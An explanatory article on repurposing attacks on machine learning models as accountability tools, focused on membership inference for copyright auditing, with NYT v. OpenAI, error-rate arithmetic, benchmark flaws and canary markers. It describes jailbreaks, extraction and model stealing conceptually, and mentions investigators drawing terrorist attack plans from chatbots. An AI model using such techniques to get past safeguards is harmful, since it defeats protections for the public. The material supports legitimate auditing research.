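# Attacks on machine learning models used as accountability tools

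## What does it mean to turn an attack on a model into an accountability tool?

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, and the company that trains it seldom publishes the data. Security researchers have devised attacks that recover private records from models, copy the models or bypass their safeguards. Auditors, journalists, litigants and regulators now use the same attacks to find out what a company has built without relying on the company's own account.

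The New York Times turned an attack on a model into an accountability tool before it sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023. The newspaper suspected that the two companies had trained chatbots on millions of its articles, and it tested this much as any customer could, by typing prompts and reading the replies. Some replies reproduced Times text nearly verbatim, and the newspaper included them in its complaint. OpenAI answered that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence, so the same prompts served as both an attack and a test. A later Times brief, covered in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes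 OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), said the prompting had taken far less effort, just the opening words of an article. The dispute has since drawn in more newspapers, including those of USA Today Co., which sued in October 2026, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*.

In this case the Times is the tester, meaning whoever runs an attack for accountability. OpenAI is the audited party, the company or body whose model the tester probes. The court is the third party, which did not see the attack being run and has to decide what it proves. In other cases the third party is a regulator or a newspaper's readers.

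### Four attacks and their second use

Membership inference is a test that uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given record was in its training data. Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts an example, so the examples it was trained on tend to have low loss. The simplest version of the test flags any record whose loss falls below a threshold, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses this version as its running example. Merely confirming that a record was in the data can do harm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that somebody's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

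Training-data extraction means getting a model to output passages or records from its training data. It depends on memorization, which means that the model retains specific training data in a way that lets somebody recover it. An attacker might want email addresses or phone numbers. According to NIST, an attack yields more when the attacker already knows more, and researchers have extracted fragments of Times articles by starting from a single sentence. A publisher testing a model for its own work is unusually well placed because it has the whole text.

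Model stealing, also called model extraction, means using a model's answers to queries to build an imitation of it, called a surrogate. An attacker wants the surrogate to reveal something the owner keeps confidential or to help prepare other attacks, while a tester wants to learn how the original makes decisions, such as whether a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants of one sex. The surrogate need not match the original exactly. NIST reports that exact extraction is impossible and that attackers instead aim for a different model with similar performance on the same task.

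A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An attacker wants the forbidden output, but a tester usually wants only to know whether the safeguard failed.

| Attack | What the original attacker wants | What a tester wants to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | To learn that a person's record is in a sensitive dataset | The company trained its model on this work or this person's data |
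| Training-data extraction | The private or valuable data itself | The model retains this text or record |
| Model stealing | A copy of the model, or a stepping stone to other attacks | The model decides on these grounds |
| Jailbreak | Output that the provider tries to block | The safeguard does, or does not, hold |

In nearly every row of the table, the auditor (right-hand column) has to show more than the attacker (middle column). For example, a thief needs only a working copy of the model, but an auditor must also show that the copy treats applicants as the original does.

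### Where the idea came from

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2024), a survey of socially useful attacks, dates the turn towards them to 2020. That year, Albert, Penney and colleagues set out the argument in a short paper, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and defences against them, and it usually assumes that a defended model is a better one. Albert's group of legal scholars and security specialists asked who gets hurt when the defence works. Their main case was facial recognition, where they pointed out that any defence that stops a mask from hiding a bank robber also stops it from hiding a protester.

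Two of the paper's examples concern accountability. Membership inference could tell a person whether a company had put their photograph in a facial recognition database, which might determine whether they can bring a case. And where a closed model decides who gets credit, attacks that retrieve the model "may be one of the only ways" to find out whether race or gender factors into the decision. (The paper lists this under model inversion, a family of attacks that recovers private features of the data, but the attack described is closer to model stealing.) Defending a model against these attacks therefore also makes it harder to investigate. The paper's proposed remedies are mostly voluntary commitments by vendors, modelled on efforts to restrain the spyware trade, and it acknowledges that none is perfect.

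A year later, a partly different group, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), tried to explain in *Adversarial for Good?* why so few specialists had taken up the idea. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had introduced a rule for its 2020 meeting that every submission must include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. The group picked out 91 papers on attacks and defences from the 1,918 accepted, and 88 of them had a statement. At least two readers labelled the assumptions in each statement.

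Of the 88 statements, 62 treated robustness, a model's resistance to attack, as good in itself, whatever the model was for. Another 11 did not, and 15 were unclear. Attackers were described as bad and defenders as good in 38 statements, while 8 rejected that view and 42 took no position.

These counts are debatable evidence of what researchers believe. The statements were compulsory, and 58 of them mainly restated the paper's conclusions or future work, so some of these "values" may be boilerplate. Albert and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the statements being accurate. They also excluded attacks on the privacy of training data, so the counts do not cover researchers who work on membership inference, the test that copyright owners use most often. Still, the pattern fits the field's record of producing tools with measures of success that suit an attacker.

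Al-Maliki and colleagues, in their later survey, call attacks neutral tools whose effect depends on intent. Albert and co-authors denied in 2021 that the technology is neutral, because machine learning favours whoever has the most data and computing power. For accountability, the more pressing problem is that a person who runs one of these attacks in good faith can still get the wrong answer. Somebody has to work out how often this happens, which the 2020 paper by Albert and co-authors left open.

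### Access and error rates

Any claim that an attack works depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. For an outsider, the assumption about access matters most. An attacker with white-box access sees everything, including the model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access can only send queries and see the answers. NIST also describes cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. It explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

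"Black-box access" can refer to different kinds of access. Some interfaces return the probability the model gave to each word, while others return only the words, and some cap the number of queries. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, count word probabilities as part of black-box access. The loss test above needs these probabilities, but an ordinary chat window does not show them. A journalist may therefore read that a test works with black-box access and then find that it cannot run on the product in question.

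The threat model for an audit also has to include a defender. The audited party has every reason to interfere, and it can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones or change the model between the test and the hearing. In the survey by Al-Maliki and colleagues, socially useful attacks outside security work are assumed to face no defender, which is wrong for an audit, though it may be right for someone altering a holiday photograph so that image generators cannot misuse it.

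Membership tests also make errors. The true positive rate is the share of training items that a test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 articles, and a company trained a model on 100 of them. A test that flags 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. Even with that low false positive rate, 45 of the 105 flagged articles, more than two in five, were wrongly flagged. If the company had used only 10 of the articles, the same rates would give about 6 correct flags and 50 wrong ones.

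### Convincing somebody else

An attacker can use a test that is poor for most people if it is very accurate for a few. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Their average accuracy is the same, but A is a serious breach of privacy and B is useless. AUC, a popular summary measure, also hides the breach. It is the chance that a test scores a random positive above a random negative, and for A it is close to 0.5, the value for guessing. Misses do the attacker little harm, and a false alarm only wastes some effort without anyone else hearing of it.

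Even with Attack A, a tester is worse off than an attacker. The attacker can use whichever records the attack works on, but a novelist who wants to know about one novel can't substitute another. Unless that novel is among the 0.1% of records on which the attack works, the result is no better than a random guess.

The real test that Carlini's group examined has the opposite fault. They ran the simple loss test on an image classifier, using equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside its training data, and the test was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the clearest members, it was right 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it marked as never used, it was right every time, so for that model, at least, the test would have been more useful to a developer denying that a picture was used than to someone trying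 to prove that it was.

A false alarm in an audit wrongly accuses a company, so the third party will want to know how likely one is. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "training data proof" for the evidence a tester would need to persuade someone like a judge. Such a proof must show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if it had never been trained on the work. In a laboratory, researchers can train models with and without the work and compare them. Outsiders cannot do that with a large commercial model, and the paper concludes that the usual membership tests cannot supply the proof.

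The audited party will also dispute accusations that it trained on a particular record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) examines how it could do so when the accusation is correct. Models learn in many small steps, each from a small batch of examples, and an outsider can check the training by re-running it from a log of these steps. Kong's group showed that an owner can forge the log by replacing each batch that contains the disputed record with one that doesn't but changes the model by almost the same amount. The forged log looks like an honest account of training without the record. On two standard sets of small images, this worked for at least 98.8% and 87.8% of the training examples, though not for unusual ones.

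That finding needs some care because it comes from small models and because the owner has to be willing to present a false history in court, a risk that the mathematics leaves out. Kong and colleagues also exempt companies that attack their own models before release to measure privacy leakage, a threat that the UK's data protection regulator has flagged. In that case the company owns the model, runs the test and reads the result, so nobody has a motive to contest it, and the company can check each answer against its own data.

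Ertan and colleagues describe the contested version as an exchange between an accuser, an accused and a judge. The judge cannot see the training data and has to set the score above which the test counts as positive. The accused may have paraphrased the text before training on it. In their view, a test result is not reliable evidence if such paraphrasing could overturn it. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about books, the court based its ruling on documents and the company's own admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

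A membership test can be correct and still not provide the evidence a copyright claim needs. Copyright law requires a plaintiff to show substantial similarity between the defendant's output and the protected work. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024), a study of image generators, observes that a membership test gives only a yes or a no, with no picture to compare.

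### Success and failure are not mirror images

If the Times had prompted the model for weeks without recovering any text from its articles, it could not have told why from the chat window alone. The articles might not have been in the training data, or they might have been there without the model memorizing them. The model might also have memorized them, but a filter blocked the text or the tester stopped one attempt too early.

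A successful attack is harder to explain away than a failed one, because it shows that something is possible, while a failure shows only that one attempt did not work. To show that some input gets past a safeguard, a tester needs only one example, such as the terrorist attack plans that US government investigators drew from four chatbots (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Showing that no input gets past it would require testing everything anybody could type. For this reason, NIST warns that evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck", and adds that they describe a model at one moment, before the next attack or update.

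An attack shows only that an output is possible, and OpenAI objected that the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its results. The number of attempts hardly matters for deciding whether the model retains Times articles, because one long passage is nearly enough to show that it does. But it is central to deciding whether ordinary readers can use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper.

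It is also not always obvious whether an attack has succeeded. A tester can compare extracted text with the original. With a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the output was harmful or only sounded harmful. A surrogate model can match the original model more or less closely, and one that agrees with it on ten thousand queries may disagree on the next. A flag from a membership test is the weakest evidence of success, because it may be a false positive, and the tester can't judge how likely that is without knowing the test's false positive rate.

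A failure to flag an article gives some evidence that it wasn't used in training, provided the tester knows the test's true positive rate. In the example of the 1,000 articles, the test cleared 895, of which 40 had been used in training. Clearing an article therefore lowered the chance that it had been used from 10% to about 4.5%, which is far from proof that it wasn't. Measuring the true positive rate, 60% in this example, also requires trying the test on articles known to be in the training data, and usually only the audited party can identify those. In July 2026 the Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

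## Can a membership test prove that a model was trained on a particular work?

In the 1,000-article example, the publisher knew that its test wrongly flagged 5% of the articles the company had not used. Nobody supplies that figure for a commercial model, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot work it out. They reach this conclusion by treating membership inference as a hypothesis test, the procedure medical researchers use to decide whether a drug worked or the patients got better by chance.

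### A world without the work

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the unexciting explanation that the tester hopes to rule out. For a novelist, it is that the company trained its model without the novel. The tester then computes a test statistic, a single number that should come out differently if the null hypothesis is false. Most membership tests use the model's loss on the text, or something calculated from it. Finally, the tester chooses which values would be surprising enough under the null hypothesis to justify an accusation. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of getting one of those values anyway:

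FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is a model trained on D₀

Here x is the novel, T is the test statistic, S is the set of values that lead to an accusation, and D₀ is the company's training data with the novel removed. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so repeated runs on D₀ produce slightly different models. The false positive rate is the share of those models that would lead to a false accusation.

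The phrase "without the novel" needs a precise definition. In a laboratory, researchers draw the training set at random from a larger collection, so they know what a set without a given record looks like. Outsiders don't know what else is in ChatGPT's training data, which might include a near-copy of the novel. To define the phrase, Zhang's group imagines that the company collects everything, including the novel, and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the novel before training. Under the null hypothesis, the company removed the novel. Something similar happens in practice when a web crawler skips a page or a copyright filter deletes it.

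To measure the false positive rate directly, a tester would have to retrain the model many times on D₀. But the tester does not have the data (otherwise no test would be needed), seldom knows the exact training procedure, and could not afford to repeat it.

### Three substitutes for retraining

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by testing different texts on the one model they can query. The simplest way is to collect texts that cannot have been in the training data, such as articles published after training ended, and count how often the test flags them. Zhang's group uses an invented example to show how that count can mislead. Suppose that, by chance, a novel left out of the training data gets a very low loss in half of training runs, while every other unused text always gets a high loss. A test that treats low loss as proof would be wrong about the novel in half of those runs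 but would show no false alarms on the other texts.

One can remedy that fault by checking how the model ranks the work among alternatives that could equally well have been published in its place. If the author drew the work at random from 100 such texts, a model unaffected by the draw will rank it first about one time in 100, whatever the model's quirks. Publishers can arrange such a draw in advance by planting canaries, but a novelist whose book is already out has to find the alternatives afterwards.

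Later articles make poor alternatives because they mention later events. A model whose training ended in 2022 will probably predict a 2021 article about the pandemic better than a 2023 article about a Chinese balloon over North America, even if neither was in its training data.

To narrow this gap, Meeus and colleagues compared scientific preprints from the month before a model's cutoff date, when data collection supposedly ended, with preprints from the month after. Zhang's group accepts that this helps but points to other problems. A tester cannot use the method on older works. The cutoff date may be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data comes from after the official date. A company may also have copied a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, in which case the test would cover only articles the company never had and miss the older ones it used.

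Maini and colleagues proposed using unpublished drafts in a method called dataset inference. If a model predicts the published article much better than the drafts, the difference should come from training. But editors improve drafts, and a model may predict the edited version better for that reason alone. Publication also changes the rest of the web, and Zhang's group considers this a much more serious flaw.

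One example supposes that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book could just as easily have been *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. The two versions of the text would then be ideal for a test that compares how well a model predicts each one. But if a company removes every excerpt of the books from its training data and trains on the rest of the web, the model will very likely still predict the Harry Potter version better, because the web is full of encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter and has none about Leo Osborne. The test would wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the books. A fair comparison would need a second version of the web, in which people had been writing about Leo Osborne since 1997.

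Some authors who sued OpenAI offered evidence with the same weakness. They pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model can learn a book's plot from Wikipedia without being trained on the book itself.

This argument is hard to answer for closed models. However, it sets a demanding standard, since courts often hear evidence whose error rate nobody has measured in the case at hand, such as an eyewitness's memory. The argument is also somewhat weaker when a developer publishes its data and training recipe, because an outsider with enough computing power can then retrain at least part of the model.

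### Benchmarks that gave the answer away

Published experiments may not give a tester a reliable error rate, because members and non-members in some of their benchmarks can be distinguished without querying a model. Members are items known or suspected to be in a model's training data, and non-members are items that researchers collected separately for comparison. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight of these benchmarks in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. On all eight, simple "blind" classifiers that used only the text did better than the best published attack. Five of the results are below; higher is better in each row.

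| Benchmark | What gave members away | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | Dates and events | True positive rate at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Old books from Project Gutenberg | Mainly the format of the preface | True positive rate at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions | Traces of machine translation | True positive rate at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
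| Extracts from recent and older books | Choice of words | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Preprints from adjacent months | Technical terms in fashion | True positive rate at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the clues were tiny. Project Gutenberg, an online library, had changed the ending of a web link in its prefaces from .htm to .html, which helped to separate the books it added earlier (the members) from those it added later. The two-month comparison of preprints was meant to remove such clues, but papers from the later month were still about 25 times more likely to contain the term "GPT-4".

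The blind classifier's win shows that a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence of detecting membership. If an expert witness quoted such a score in court, somebody could match it without querying the model. The comparison doesn't prove that an attack learned nothing from the model, however. The blind classifier won by less than one percentage point on three of the eight benchmarks, and when it had only the text of the Gutenberg books, it caught 16.6% of members, slightly fewer than the published attack.

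Tests on image generators had the same problem. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* attributes earlier successes to two flaws. Researchers had attacked models trained for hundreds of passes over a small set of pictures, whereas large commercial models typically get one or two passes over a huge set, or they had taken members and non-members from visibly different collections. The attacks did much worse once the benchmark corrected both flaws. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, reports a similar drop for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. When members and non-members came from the same source, every published attack fell to an AUC of about 0.51. Gomez also found that the gap between members and non-members shrinks as the training set grows, which is discouraging for anyone testing the largest models.

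### Strong attacks under controlled conditions

The failures on fair benchmarks could mean that the attacks were too weak or that there was little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to find out which by running a strong attack that required a lot of computation, described in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each attack compared the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained with that text and some without it, to see which group it resembled.

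Even so, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 whenever the target model was trained in the usual way, with a single pass over a dataset suited to its size. The highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC against the largest model was 0.553. More passes made the attack stronger. Its AUC against one model rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

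The individual verdicts are more worrying for a tester than the averages. Hayes and colleagues took a pool of texts, half of them members, and examined the 1,000 that the attack scored as most likely to be members. Of those 1,000, 287 were not members. For many texts, the verdict was close to random and could change if the researchers retrained the model with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples. A novelist could therefore win or lose a case because of the choice of seed.

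In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic model, the language model OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the model along with its training data and the order in which the model received it. The smallest version has about 1 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on another 50 billion in a second stage. Banaei's group reran this second stage with the same data in the same order, except for some documents they swapped in.

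They had matched those documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty for the original model, then flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to include in training. The institute's own model, trained without the swaps, served as the comparison. This carried out the coin flip that Zhang had only imagined, at least for a batch of documents added together.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The group had searched the published training data for earlier copies of these documents, and each inserted document went in only once. Training left a definite trace, since the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs. But the average gain over the partner was only about 2% per token, and it varied too much from pair to pair to be much help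 in judging any single document. The test had an AUC of 0.767, and at a 1% false positive rate it identified 3.8% of the members.

At those rates, the test would correctly flag about 4 of the publisher's 100 articles used in training and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900, so only about 30% of the flags would be correct. That share would rise to 79% if the company had used half of the articles, and fall below 1% if it had used one in 500.

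Banaei and colleagues raised the share of members caught to 8.8% by adjusting for how noisy each document's score was, and to 31.4% by also setting a separate threshold for each type of document. With both changes, about 78% of accusations in the example above would be right. However, much of this improvement came from short documents. With separate thresholds but no adjustment for noise, the test caught 52% of the StackExchange posts and 5.5% of the scientific papers. With both, it caught 12.5% of the papers. A novel or a magazine feature is closer in length to a paper than to a forum post, so the improvement would probably be smaller for most authors.

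### What the tester needs to have

These results all depend on having the comparison model, which differs from the target only in the inserted documents. No real tester has one. The group also tried what a tester might have instead:

| Comparison model | AUC | Matched pairs needed for a claim about a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| A model trained by the same recipe, with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
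| The published model from before the second stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| None | 0.566 at best | – |

Retraining by the same recipe worked nearly as well as the ideal comparison, so for an open model like OLMo 2 the obstacle is mostly money and computing power. This result is a little optimistic, because the retrained model used the institute's exact mix of data, which an outsider might have to guess. Without any comparison model, no test identified more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In the example of the 1,000 articles, such a test would be wrong about at least 85% of the articles it flagged. Someone testing a closed commercial model is in roughly this position, provided the company reveals the probability of each token at all.

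A work is easier to detect when the training data contains several copies of it. When the group inserted scientific papers several times, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. Each level had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unusual papers could have moved the threshold, but the trend is steep. This should help the owners of popular works, which tend to appear on many websites.

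*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) is less encouraging. It counted how often passages occur in the published training data of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found no sign of membership in the loss for passages with between 1 and 1,000 copies. A signal appeared only above 1,000. The most likely reason for the difference is that Banaei's group had a close comparison model, which made it possible to correct for how easy each text is to predict. Without such a model, eight copies may be far too few to reveal membership.

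Before releasing a model, companies train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full recipe for this training to both of their models. 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC fell to 0.697, and the StackExchange posts lost most of their advantage, dropping from 0.962 to 0.745. The effect also fades as training continues. Documents inserted early in the second stage kept at most about a fifth of their initial gain by the end of that stage.

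The experiment covers one small model and one late stage of its training, and the inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens in that stage. Each document began at the start of a block of training text, which may have made it easier to detect. The group planned the basic test in advance but added the noise adjustment, the separate thresholds and the analysis of collections later, so the results from those additions need repeating. Nobody has run the same experiment on a model of commercial size. Hayes and colleagues found that membership tests worked better on larger models when the amount of training data stayed the same, but companies usually increase model size and data together.

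### From one work to a collection

The same weak traces add up across documents. With 13 matched pairs and the ideal comparison model, Banaei's group could detect training on the inserted documents as a group 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. With the noise adjustment, 7 pairs were enough. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a much stronger position than a novelist with one book, provided it only needs to show that the company used its archive, and not which articles.

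However, the newspaper also needs a matched set of articles that it knows the company did not use. The researchers had one because they had chosen at random which articles to include. A newspaper would have to use later articles or unpublished drafts, and Zhang's objections to those apply to a thousand articles as much as to one.

A membership test can give a false positive if the comparison documents are a different kind of text from the work in question. Training still raised the probability of scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted, because the model had trained on many other papers. The uninserted papers gained 0.042 on average on the study's scale, more than the 0.023 that insertion added to a paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers that the model had never trained on with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more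 than 99.9% of the time. Testing more documents would not have helped, since the mismatch affects all of them in the same direction. A university press that compared its journals with forum posts could wrongly conclude, with near certainty, that a model had trained on the journals.

### Near-copies and look-alikes

News agencies sell the same story to hundreds of outlets, and websites copy one another. A company may therefore have trained a model on a near-copy of an article without having the article itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how this affects a membership test. They trained versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on news stories, with and without particular articles, and set the test's threshold in the usual way, on models whose data contained neither the article nor anything like it.

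The membership test worked almost perfectly when the training data contained no near-copies of the articles being tested. When near-copies were present, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of the articles that had a near-copy in the training data but were not in it themselves, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate for articles without near-copies stayed close to 1%.

The real false positive rate depends on how common near-copies are. If one in five of the articles a company did not use has a near-copy in its training data, the rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 99.7%, or about 21%. Removing duplicates before training doesn't solve the problem, because deduplication software deletes only texts above some level of similarity. When Liu's group ran such a filter and retrained the model, near-copies below the limit still caused false flags more than 90% of the time, at a nominal false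 positive rate of 5%. A stricter threshold reduces false accusations, but in their experiment it also stopped the test from detecting any members that had no near-copies.

The group recommends that testers give no verdict on an exact text unless they can rule out near-copies. The test can still support the claim that the model trained on this text or something very like it. That may be enough for a copyright owner, since Ertan and colleagues point out that copyright protects expression and not just exact duplicates. It is less useful to a newspaper that has licensed its stories to other websites, because the near-copy may have come from one of them. It is of little use to a patient who wants to know whether a hospital's model used their own record rather than a similar patient's.

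Membership tests also tend to flag pictures that merely resemble a training example without being copies of it, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found for image classifiers in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. False positive rates on such pictures were up to several thousand times the rate on the dataset as a whole. The paper imagines a trial in which an auditor gives the judge a list of pictures that a company allegedly used for training. The company responds with similar pictures that everyone agrees it could not have used, for example because they appeared only after training, and asks the judge to run the auditor's test on those. The company can mount this defence without knowing how the test works.

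Some of the pictures in the study came from a generator or from altering other images, and a judge might reasonably give those less weight. Still, forensic science supports testing on look-alikes. Rezaei and Liu note that DNA analysts adjust the odds of a chance match for the suspect's ethnic group, because some genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. They also cite studies in which firearms examiners matched ammunition to guns. The false positive rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the choices and 1.5% when it might be missing. Trying a membership test only on unrelated non-members is likewise easier than trying it on look-alikes.

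### Before a judge

Ertan and colleagues start from the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, under which technical evidence must be reliable to be admissible. The judge in their imagined trial needs a single threshold, but the right one varies with the model and the difficulty of the text. For OLMo 2, scientific papers scored highest among the documents not used in training, so a single threshold high enough to avoid flagging them missed many forum posts that a separate threshold would have caught. Rewording the text before training also weakens the tests, though Ertan's group still measured AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 in the models that retained most. They conclude that the tests are insufficient on their own, which does not rule out using them alongside other evidence.

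The best argument for using a membership test as evidence is that a flag can raise the odds of membership without proving it. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the basic test was 3.8 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8. If a company's emails already suggest a 50% chance that it trained on a book, a flag raises the probability to 79%. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and a flag of this strength would meet that standard if the starting probability were above about 21%.

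Those figures assume that the multiplier is known, so Zhang's objection applies to them too. In the experiment by Liu's group, a flag was strong evidence when there were no near-copies, multiplying the odds by about 62, but when there were near-copies it multiplied them by about 1, which is no evidence at all. Before relying on a flag, a tester would have to search the web for copies and quotations of the work, and try the test on the most similar texts that the company cannot have used. The case is strongest when the model's training recipe is public and the test covers a large collection or a work that appears many times in the data.

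A tester can also use a flag to decide where to look next, as Rezaei and Liu suggest, because a false alarm then leads to an unnecessary search rather than an accusation. Liu and colleagues name the records that could settle the question: the training data, signed lists of its contents, and logs of what the company accessed. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to produce these records, and the Times's request for sanctions against OpenAI concerns such a search.

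## Which tests of training data keep the risk of a false accusation known?

A publisher can know the false positive rate of a membership test if it adds a random marker, called a canary, to its text before publication. Ordinary membership tests have no known rate because nobody outside the company can see how the same model would behave without the text. The researchers who retrained OLMo 2 solved this problem by choosing at random which documents to include. A publisher doesn't control the training data, so it makes the random choice earlier, when it picks the canary.

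### The ranking test

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Similarly, suppose a newspaper picks one string at random from a list of 10,000 random strings and hides it in the code of its web pages, where readers won't see it but a crawler may collect it. When a company releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 10,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the company trained on the pages, the published string should be near the top.

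The newspaper decides in advance to accuse the company only if the published string is among the top k of the N candidates. The false positive rate is then at most k divided by N:

FPR ≤ k/N

If the company did not train on the string, the draw had no effect on the model, so the ranking would have been the same whichever string the newspaper had drawn. The newspaper was equally likely to draw any of the N strings, and only k of them can be in the top k, so the chance that it drew one of those is at most k/N.

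With 10,000 candidates, a newspaper that accuses the company whenever its string ranks in the top 100 has a false positive rate of at most 1%. If it accuses only when its string ranks first, the rate is at most 0.01%. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the company's other data or its training method. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, too many to try, so a tester would compare the real number with a random sample of the others. The sample size limits how low a false positive rate the tester can claim. With 999 alternatives, the lowest is 1 in 1,000, even if the real number ranks first.

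The proof requires a random draw. An editor who picks a string because it looks neat may pick one that a language model can easily predict. Cheating is a more serious worry, because anyone who can query the model before naming the marker can name the string that ranks first. A court would want proof that the newspaper fixed both the list and the draw before the company collected its data, such as a sealed copy held by a third party.

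The marker must also have no influence on the rest of the training data. Zhang's Harry Potter example fails this requirement because the name the author chose spread across the web. People have little reason to quote a meaningless string they cannot see, but websites that copy whole pages will copy the string too. A positive result then shows that the company trained on the marked text, but not where the company got it. A dishonest publisher could post its marker widely online and wait for a crawler to collect it. But a news agency could give each customer a different string, which might reveal whose copy the company used.

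### How often a marker has to appear

The bound covers only false accusations, so a test that meets it may still miss most real cases. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that included books they had planted with made-up sequences. They could detect only long sequences repeated many times, and even then the AUC was 0.75, so the test would rank an unused trap above a used one a quarter of the time. They also did not rank each trap against random alternatives, so their method does not bound the false positive rate, as Zhang's group notes.

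Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, did use random alternatives, and found a way to try the test on a large model without training one. Programmers often post hashes, which are random-looking strings that software computes from a file. They looked for hashes in the published training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They then compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same kind. Detection became reliable, at a false positive rate below 5%, for hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Longer hashes needed far fewer occurrences. One 128-character hash stood out clearly after 12, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100.

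A newspaper can easily reach 90 copies, because it can put the same string on thousands of pages. A novelist with one book is again worse off, because repeating a string within one document may not be enough. Two of the long hashes in BLOOM's data occurred many times but left only a weak trace, and Wei and colleagues found that most of the repeats were within a single document. The threshold of 90 may also be too low for newer models. BLOOM was trained on 341 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as the smallest OLMo 2, and in the group's experiments a marker became harder to detect as the training data grew, unless the model grew too.

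### Watermarked text

Anyone who notices a hidden string can delete it, but a watermark is harder to remove because the random choice affects the wording. In the most common design, the owner has a language model rephrase the text. At each word, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software makes the model more likely to choose green words. A model that later trains on the rephrased text becomes slightly more likely to use the same words.

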